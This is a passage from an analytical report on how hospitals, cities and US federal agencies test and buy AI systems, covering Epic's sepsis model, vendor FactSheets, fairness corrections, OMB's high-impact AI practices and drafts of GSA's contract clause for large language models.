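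Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* that the data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion unintentionally. A hospital could have exposed the problem with a requirement such as: "Before anyone orders antibiotics or a blood culture, the model must flag at least half of the patients who develop sepsis, and it must flag at most five patients for each true case." At Michigan, the original model flagged a fifth of the patients with sepsis before such orders, and it flagged about 20 patients for each true case.

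### The second version

Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in the second half of 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients.

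Epic's updated sepsis model is clearly better than the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were about right. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis.

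These AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home. A model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained wrist, and including many such patients raises the AUC. Dutta and colleagues found that at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, the new model had an AUC of 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

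False alarms also remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. The positive predictive value was then between 13% and 26%. At Michigan, about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

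The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour for patients without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded those who met the definition of sepsis during that time. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Counting patients instead of individual scores also makes a model look more accurate. Many studies do this, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 when they counted each hospital visit once, but 0.72 when they counted every score. A patient may receive dozens of scores during a stay, and a patient-level evaluation treats one high score at any time before sepsis begins as a success. A nurse deciding how to respond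 to an alert needs to know how often similar alerts are right.

In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Local validation

Mass General Brigham tested the new model before deciding whether to use it. Its staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 past encounters. From March to August 2024, they ran it on every adult patient without showing clinicians the scores, an approach similar to the "ghost mode" that the UK's data protection regulator recommends. Hiding the scores avoided a problem in the four-site study, where clinicians could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count as evidence of infection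 under Sepsis-3, so the alert itself can make a prediction more likely to be counted as correct.

The results of the silent test also varied with the definition of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under the CDC's definition (AUC 0.85) and 2,366 under the definition that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, uses to judge hospitals (AUC 0.94). At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases and typically gave 3.4 hours' warning, but it flagged more than a fifth of all encounters, and about 11% of those were true cases. A hospital can use these figures to judge whether it has enough nurses to respond.

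Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. The survey they cite, by Nong and colleagues (2025), found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% said they had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked it for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a check could have been anything from a six-month silent test to a simple spreadsheet analysis.

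Most hospitals have enough patients to check a sepsis model's accuracy themselves. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 5% would have 250 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about six percentage points. But someone has to extract the scores, apply a definition of sepsis and review a sample of records by hand, and a small hospital may have nobody who can do this. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this work, as they already employ clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. A shared regional team seems more realistic for hospitals that can't afford their own data scientists.

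Testing also cannot settle what staff should do after an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a Nevada hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, a nurse, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs because her kidneys were failing. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to give it anyway, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Whether or not she had sepsis, the hospital had specified a treatment to follow the alert without making it easy for a nurse to object.

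### Federal rules

No federal agency checks every such model before hospitals use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if they can independently review the basis for its advice. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance saying that it considers software that warns of sepsis a device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from a company other than Epic. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA issued it after hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's model. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some decision-support software.

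Since the start of 2025, a separate US health department rule, HTI-1, has required companies with certified records systems to give users a standard list of facts about the predictive models they supply, including how they tested the models. The rule sets no minimum accuracy. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the disclosure requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Hospitals that wanted the information would then have to negotiate for it or send the vendor a questionnaire.

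### What a randomised trial can add

Breast cancer screening shows how much more evidence a buyer could ask for. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

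The researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, including those that screening had missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial has not shown that AI prevents deaths, and its results may not apply to other software or to countries that screen differently.

A randomised trial has the advantage of measuring what the software adds to clinicians' work. A sepsis model that only flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis can have an AUC of 0.87, but in a trial those treated with it would fare no better than those treated without it.

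The evidence that Epic's model helps patients is weaker. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they adopted it. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death after one hospital system introduced an alert. Dutta and colleagues warn that such before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

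The model has had at least one stronger test. Epic (2021) cited an independent study that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This was probably the randomised trial that Tarabichi and colleagues ran in an emergency department. The result is encouraging, and the trial shows that hospitals can run randomised tests of a sepsis alert. But a trial in one emergency department cannot show how the model will perform elsewhere in a hospital, or at hospitals with many cancer patients, where the original version was less accurate.

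Few hospitals could run a trial as large as Sweden's, and the model might change before the results arrived. Epic is better placed to run one. The next time it updates the model, it could offer the new version first to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals that want it, then compare deaths, antibiotic use and the time staff spend on alerts between the two halves. Hospitals would have to agree to wait their turn and share their results, and they could make this arrangement a condition of adopting the update.

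## What public buyers can find out from AI vendors, and what they can change

Hospitals could turn on Epic's sepsis model without a purchasing process that required someone to ask how well it worked, and American cities often acquire AI similarly. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees who handle technology purchasing or oversight in seven cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves, so their influence over it depended largely on how they bought it.

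### Routes that avoid competitive bidding

A large purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, in which the city describes what it needs and invites bids. Staff score the bids, the city negotiates a contract with the winner, and in some cities the council votes on it. One employee showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten evaluators scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan and its team's qualifications. IT staff commonly check that software is secure, easy to set up and compatible with the city's other systems. They don't usually ask how often the software is wrong, because in an ordinary software purchase people assume the program does what its programmers intended.

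So competitive bidding gives someone an occasion to write a requirement, though not necessarily a sensible one. Small purchases often provide no such occasion. Local rules let employees spend up to a certain amount on a government payment card at their own discretion. A procurement director explained that these limits use price to measure risk. Price is a reasonable measure for office chairs, but less so for AI tools, many of which are cheap or free. In one city an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might then have used it to improve its models. The IT leader who recalled this said it was hard to find out about cheap tools before colleagues had bought them.

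Cities can also acquire technology without bidding when a vendor donates it. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as philanthropy. Cities also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating its terms.

Vendors can also add AI to software that a city already uses. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Other cities struggled to turn off AI features in software they depended on, and some vendors refused to let them opt out. A city can't replace the system most of its staff work in as easily as it can replace a video-call service.

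Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches local governments by routes like these. Their nineteen interviews can't establish the exact share, especially since the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, mostly from larger cities. Purchases that never reach a central office are also hard to count.

Some cities have closed part of the gap. One requires a contract and a written scope of work even for a donation. Three have set up a separate AI review that can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. In one city, staff request this review through the existing online purchasing system, so the reviewers are fairly confident that they will catch any AI someone tries to buy.

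Even a formal contract may contain little about reliability. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability, the category that includes bias testing. That last group is about 90 provisions, or fewer than one for every two contracts. The number of provisions is a crude measure, since one enforceable limit on false accusations would matter more than a dozen clauses about reports. But according to Kim and Kesari, Michigan's contracts for MiDAS and its replacement had no meaningful provisions for independent performance audits.

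The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall. Employees in several cities regretted the terms they had negotiated after they started using the software and problems appeared. One city that was having trouble reaching its vendor found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

### Twenty-three questions for the vendor

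Many city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they did not know what to ask vendors. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor what would happen if it gave residents wrong information. San José launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023 partly to help with this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an article co-written by a San José employee, reported that the coalition released templates in March 2024, including standard contract clauses and a form called the AI FactSheet. The coalition then had more than 150 member agencies. By June 2026, according to Kim and Kesari, it had members from 900 agencies.

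The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, including what a system is for, what data the vendor trained it on, how well it performs and who has tested it independently. The coalition keeps a searchable register of completed sheets, and vendors must submit one to join. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, leaving each government to judge the quality of the answers.

For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined the 39 sheets vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers on the sheets from 1 to 3, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

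Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed, and another wrote that it had collected its data by "proprietary methods". Ten more sheets identified the type of data but seldom its source. For instance, a vendor of software for reviewing building permits said it had used past project files from municipalities but did not name the municipalities.

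Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though most of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. The vendors that gave numbers often did not describe the test behind them, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. One vendor answered the performance question by saying that its software cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent, which is useful for a manager to know but does not show whether the reports were correct.

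Vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. They expected anything they wrote to a government to become public under freedom-of-information law, and one warned that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". Several saw the register as a marketplace where customers might first see their product through the sheet. Many had also built their product on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and did not know what data that company had used.

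These are decent reasons to leave out training data, but not to leave out error rates. A vendor can test its own chatbot without knowing how OpenAI trained the model inside it, and can publish the result without revealing its methods. Vendors more likely leave out error rates because publishing them would lose sales. If one vendor reports that its product is right 85% of the time and its rival writes "high accuracy", a busy official may well prefer the rival.

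Better answers from vendors would not be enough, because someone still has to interpret them. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of performance but did not know what value would be good. She and others wanted clear thresholds. The available templates deliberately leave each city to set its own, which is difficult for a city without a data scientist.

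Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation but cannot replace testing. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and recommend combining them with independent audits, pilots and tests of the system. When a vendor gives a vague answer, such as that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who reviews what. One official said that a vendor had answered openly, if imperfectly, because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha".

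The evidence that the sheets don't work as a test is stronger than the evidence that they lead to useful conversations with vendors. The researchers scored the sheets, but they relied on interviewees' accounts of what happened afterwards and did not measure how often vendors gave an error rate in response to a follow-up question. Johnson and colleagues heard of one case in which a vendor of autonomous drones disclosed where the drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to avoid using them there. They heard many more stories of vendors refusing to answer, including when cities asked for accuracy figures for each demographic group.

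Vendors have more reason to answer when the person asking can stop the sale. In one city, no AI purchase could proceed without a review. A vendor told the IT director there that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", so she turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Giving those reviewers the power to block purchases would cost nothing, but it would lead to some arguments with the departments that want the software.

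### Correcting the scores from outside

A buyer that has already signed a contract may be unable to inspect or alter the model. It can still change how it uses the output, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group of people. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such corrections make a system fairer, using student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

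The college uses an early warning system that predicts which new students will not complete their programme, so advisers can offer them help. It bought a platform that builds the model automatically, and its data scientists can't adjust the algorithm the platform selects. The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 records of first-semester students. They then applied six published correction methods without altering the replica, and measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

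Flagging a student who would have finished anyway takes an adviser's time and may make the student feel unwelcome. If the system misses a student who will not finish, no adviser gets in touch. The table shows each method's results when the researchers used it to correct for differences between domestic and international students. A "missed" student is one the system did not flag and who did not finish.

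| Correction | Predictions changed | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Domestic non-finishers missed | International non-finishers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Choose one new threshold for everyone | 942 | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| Adjust scores separately for each group | 0 | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Relabel borderline students by group | 1,141 | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
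| Flip the predictions that seem most biased | 76 | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
| Correct one group using a stand-in model | 706 | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| Flag about half of each group | 15,485 | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

Two of the methods changed almost nothing. The new threshold brought the two groups' flag rates a little closer, but only by missing more of the domestic students who needed help. Flagging half of all students made the rates nearly equal and missed few students, but it also flagged half of the international students who would have finished. McConvey and colleagues calculate that a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have about 100 flagged students per adviser in the first weeks of term, which is too many for the list to be useful.

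The pattern was similar for gender. The method that flips predictions made the system almost equally good at recognising the men and women who would finish, by predicting success for nearly everybody. Among those who did not finish, it missed 84% of the women, up from 56%, and 73% of the men, up from 41%. A dashboard that displayed only the gender gap in recognising those who would finish would have shown an improvement. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre".

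### How group size sent two corrections the wrong way

The relabelling method and the stand-in model both widened the gap they were supposed to close. Each is meant to help a disadvantaged group, which the program has to identify. The researchers' versions chose the group with the fewest students. The college's data included 70,951 international students and 97,599 domestic ones, so the program treated international students as disadvantaged. But the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students.

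The relabelling method then labelled all international students whose estimated chance of finishing was between 40% and 60% as "will succeed", and all domestic students in that range as "at risk". The gap between the two groups' rates of predicted success grew from 16 percentage points to about 21.

The other method normally uses the model itself to test how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to a different group. A buyer can't run such tests on a vendor's model, so the researchers trained a simpler stand-in to estimate the results. In the smaller group, the program replaced predictions that seemed to depend heavily on the student's group. All 706 changes removed a flag from an international student, and the gap grew to 20 points.

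McConvey and colleagues repeated the test, treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The relabelling method now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, although it missed 50% of domestic non-finishers instead of 44%. The stand-in method changed no predictions, because its other settings also assumed that the group in need of correction would be a minority. For age and gender, the smallest group did have the lowest rate of predicted success, so a college that checked only those two characteristics would not have noticed the error.

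Whether the two methods favoured international students is debatable. A prediction of success is welcome to someone who will finish anyway, but a struggling student who gets one misses the adviser's call. The stand-in method raised the share of international non-finishers whom the system missed from 56% to 77%, while the relabelling method put more struggling domestic students on the advisers' lists. Before correcting anything, a college has to decide whether it is more worried about stigma or about missed help.

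The study covers only one college, and the researchers simulated the purchasing constraints. They could not check whether their replica makes the same predictions as the live system, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what a vendor's product would do. They also could not tell whether international students' higher predicted success reflects bias in the model or the way the college selects them. The group-size rule was part of the researchers' own versions of the methods, so a more careful programmer might have avoided it.

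Any buyer that corrects a vendor's scores can make the comparison in the table above before and after the correction, and see whether the correction has made matters worse. The table requires only the flags, the students' outcomes and their residency, all of which the college has. McConvey and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they argue that buyers lack the information to detect such a mistake, although the comparison will not show a buyer why the model scored people as it did.

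When two groups finish at different rates, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to give both the same flag rate and the same error rates while keeping its probability estimates accurate for each. A buyer has to choose which of these matters most. The college could also reconsider what it predicts. Under its administrative definition, students who transfer to another institution count as unsuccessful, just like those who fail. Adjusting the scores will not separate transfers from failures, but the college could ask for a model that does.

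### A standard for the whole purchase

In May 2025, IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems (IEEE, 2025). According to IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, work on the standard began in 2021 because traditional purchasing methods were "no longer fit for purpose". IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six processes: defining the problem, preparing the request for bids, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the contract.

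Assessing the vendor and the product separately (the third and fourth processes) is useful, because the ten evaluators who scored vendors on their plans and teams could easily have believed that they had assessed the product too. Starting with the problem is also sound, since many agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study had no record of the problem their software was meant to solve.

There is no good evidence yet that the standard leads to better purchases. IEEE SA describes its contents and offers a training course, but reports no results from buyers who have used the standard. At 177 pages, it is a lot of reading for a small town's only purchasing officer. It is also written for purchases that involve a request for bids and a contract to negotiate, so it offers little help with a free chatbot or a feature added by a software update.

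### Requirements that a test can check

A city can also write its own requirements into the request for bids. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a principle such as human control into an enforceable requirement, for example that staff can override every recommendation. The buyer makes this a mandatory clause in the contract, along with a duty to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Before accepting the system, the buyer has staff work through realistic cases and checks that the override and the log work. Other clauses can require the buyer's approval before the vendor updates the model.

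Abbasi and colleagues warn that staff may be unable to use an override because the screen is confusing or they have too little time. In a stricter acceptance test, the city would slip some wrong recommendations into the practice cases and count how many the staff reject. If staff accept nearly all of them, the override does not give the city human control over the system.

The proposal is conceptual and leaves testing on real purchases to later work. Precise wording also helps only if the buyer has asked for the right thing, as Michigan found with MiDAS. The US federal government and the EU have drafted their own contract terms, but a local buyer would still have to supply the numbers.

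### Testing before paying

Buyers can find out how well a system works most directly by trying it on their own cases. This also avoids most of the vendors' objections to the FactSheet, because the vendor only has to let the buyer run the product. It does not have to reveal its methods or training data, or know what is inside another company's model.

To test a chatbot, a city could take 300 questions that residents have asked, have staff write the correct answers, and compare them with the chatbot's. If the chatbot got 90% right, the city would know its accuracy to within three or four percentage points, which is far more than it would learn from "internal testing". It could also read the 30 wrong answers and judge how much harm each would do. A fraud detector would need a much larger sample, and a system that uses personal records would need a secure place to run.

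Good evidence, mostly from hospitals such as Michigan Medicine, shows that testing on local cases reveals faults that a vendor's figures do not. The evidence that cities can get access to systems before they sign is much weaker. Kim and Kesari describe San José's process, in which a privacy office approves low-risk requests quickly and sends high-risk ones for an impact assessment, a FactSheet, expert review and then testing. Their account shows that a city can organise such a process with its existing staff, but they give no figures for how many faulty systems it has stopped. CEIMIA's *Sandbox for Responsible AI Public Procurement* describes a plan to build trial environments with governments but reports no results so far.

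A city that can't test a system before signing can still test it afterwards. One city in Johnson and colleagues' interviews had bought a system for detecting gunshots, and the vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure them, so the staff devised their own measures. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring was the vendor's job. Vendors know their products better, but they have little incentive to report a bad result to a customer who is deciding whether to renew. Kim and Kesari's rule for high-risk systems is "no test, no renewal". It would give the buyer some leverage even if it bought the system carelessly, provided the contract comes up for renewal soon enough. Kim and Kesari examined more than 600 state contracts, whose average length was seven years.

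### Buying together

A single city is a small customer, so joint buying is the obvious way to get better terms. American states already buy jointly on a large scale. One state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and cities can adopt. Kim and Kesari report that more than 80% of the state AI contracts in that collection came through one such programme, NASPO ValuePoint, which the states' purchasing officials run.

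Joint buying spreads contract terms, but so far there is little sign that it improves them. Utah initiated many of the NASPO agreements and was one of the three states whose contracts were mostly boilerplate. When the first state leaves out a right to test, every government that adopts the contract goes without it too. A good clause would spread just as easily, so the lead state's negotiation is the best place to use scarce expertise. The GovAI Coalition's contract clauses are one source of better wording, although most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. In Europe, NL Digital Government describes EuropAI, a project in which several countries will procure and test generative AI together, but it has no results yet.

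States that buy together could also share the cost of testing, with one well-staffed team building the test and running it on cases from each state. They would still need to look at each state's results separately, since Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another. A joint contract could let each state withdraw if the system fails on that state's cases.

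## How the US federal government sets requirements for the AI it buys

The US federal government is a much bigger customer than any city, and it can set requirements for many agencies and sellers at once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, makes rules for agencies that use AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, and it writes terms for the companies that sell under them. Both offices issued new requirements for AI in 2025 and 2026, but neither set a numerical minimum for accuracy.

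### OMB's rules for agencies

The Biden administration issued two memos in 2024, one on how agencies use AI (M-24-10) and one on how they buy it. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers use, and M-25-22 covers purchases. M-25-21 puts more emphasis on speed and directs agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI. But many of the earlier safeguards remained, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

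The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. These include decisions about access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

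A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But M-25-21 does not define "principal basis", which leaves agencies a lot of discretion. For example, an agency may describe a claimant's fraud score as one of several factors that caseworkers consider, but if they follow the score 98 times in 100, it is probably the principal basis for their decisions. An agency could check by counting how often caseworkers depart from the score, though OMB does not require this.

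OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A federal agency could therefore run something like MiDAS or Robodebt without any of these safeguards, although a machine-learning system doing the same job would be high-impact. Other laws would still apply, as they did in Michigan and Australia. The memo also exempts national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices for high-impact AI.

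### Seven practices and a signature

For each high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test how the system is likely to perform in real conditions, and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights, and have someone outside the project review this |
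| Monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the system or in how staff use it |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they say |

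None of these practices sets a minimum level of performance. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate. It could approve the fraud detector from the earlier base-rate example, which is right in only 16% of its accusations. OMB could not sensibly have set one figure for the whole government, but it could have required each agency to write down its own before testing. Instead, OMB lets agencies support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an agency may never choose a figure.

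Agencies often can't inspect a vendor's model, so they must test it another way, for example by querying the system and observing its answers, or by sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back. Querying is better, because a vendor that receives the data can run the test under favourable conditions or use the data to train its model. Vought encourages agencies to guard against vendors training on test data but does not require them to.

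An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and any comments go to the official who accepts the remaining risk by signing. This is an improvement on Uber's test programme, where the published findings name nobody who approved the braking delay, but the reviewer can only comment. OMB wants a signature from an official at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably one accountable for the system's intended results. That person probably knows the work best, but may also have promised that the system would save money, as the officials behind Robodebt had. OMB could let the reviewer hold up a launch until the official has answered each objection in writing, which would add little burden.

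An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase overall risks to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. The first ground is easy to defend, since testing a flood-warning system for three more months might leave people without warnings. The second is much broader. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which can conflict with the job of deciding on waivers.

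Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. People who encounter a pilot should be able to opt out when possible. OMB sets no maximum size or length, so an agency could run a pilot for a long time.

If an agency skips a practice, OMB can intervene, but the people affected can't rely on the memo, because it creates no rights for the public.

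### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to carry out the practices or stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that month and looked at their public inventories of AI uses.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and took four others out of use. The Labor Department reported that it had complied and had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information.

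Other agencies' assurances did not quite match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and staff were still developing the monitoring. The State Department had retired one high-impact use after a pilot and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two. GSA said it had not had to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not classify uses by risk.

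Some agencies exempted systems from the practices by reclassifying them. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But the agencies made them around the time of the deadline, so the written explanations deserve some scrutiny.

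The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither updated their inventories nor replied to FedScoop. Homeland Security uses a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify to identify people during law enforcement operations. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which partly excuses its delay, but Anex-Ries noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

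Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review, even though the tool did not need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a system has little reason to seek a waiver, which it would have to report to OMB and renew each year.

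The best evidence that the deadline changed anything is probably that Veterans Affairs stopped using four systems, though the department may have had other reasons. Most of the other evidence is agencies' own statements. A completed inventory field shows that somebody recorded a test, but not how hard the test was or how well the system did.

### Purchases that began without a requirement

In the same month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The report examined 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. In some cases, a company had introduced AI to an agency that had not written a specific requirement for it, much as software companies add AI features to products that cities already use.

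None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because its policies did not require it. OMB wanted agencies to share such lessons through an online repository developed by GSA, which was one of the four. An official who had negotiated a good testing clause therefore had no routine way to pass it on. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. A sample of 13 can't show how common these problems are across the government. But federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, so the same mistakes could spread quickly.

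### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA sets its requirements for sellers in a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It published a draft in March 2026, a revised draft in June and the final text on 28 September. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general, while the later versions cover only large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a user's request. The comparison below also draws on FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

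| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Contracts for a product in which an LLM is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
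| Government's right to suspend use | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Seller's liability for removing a system after termination for cause | "Reasonable" costs, with no cap | A cap that each contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The seller answers for their compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

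The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies". GSA published the draft shortly after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over permitted uses (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). One argument for such a licence is that officials answer to the public for how they use a system and vendors do not. But a vendor may prohibit a use because its model performs poorly at it, and the draft made no exception for that.

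GSA narrowed this broad licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), but kept it irrevocable. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that a contractor using another company's model can't guarantee that the supplier will never end the contractor's own licence.

### From "unbiased" to "reasonable efforts"

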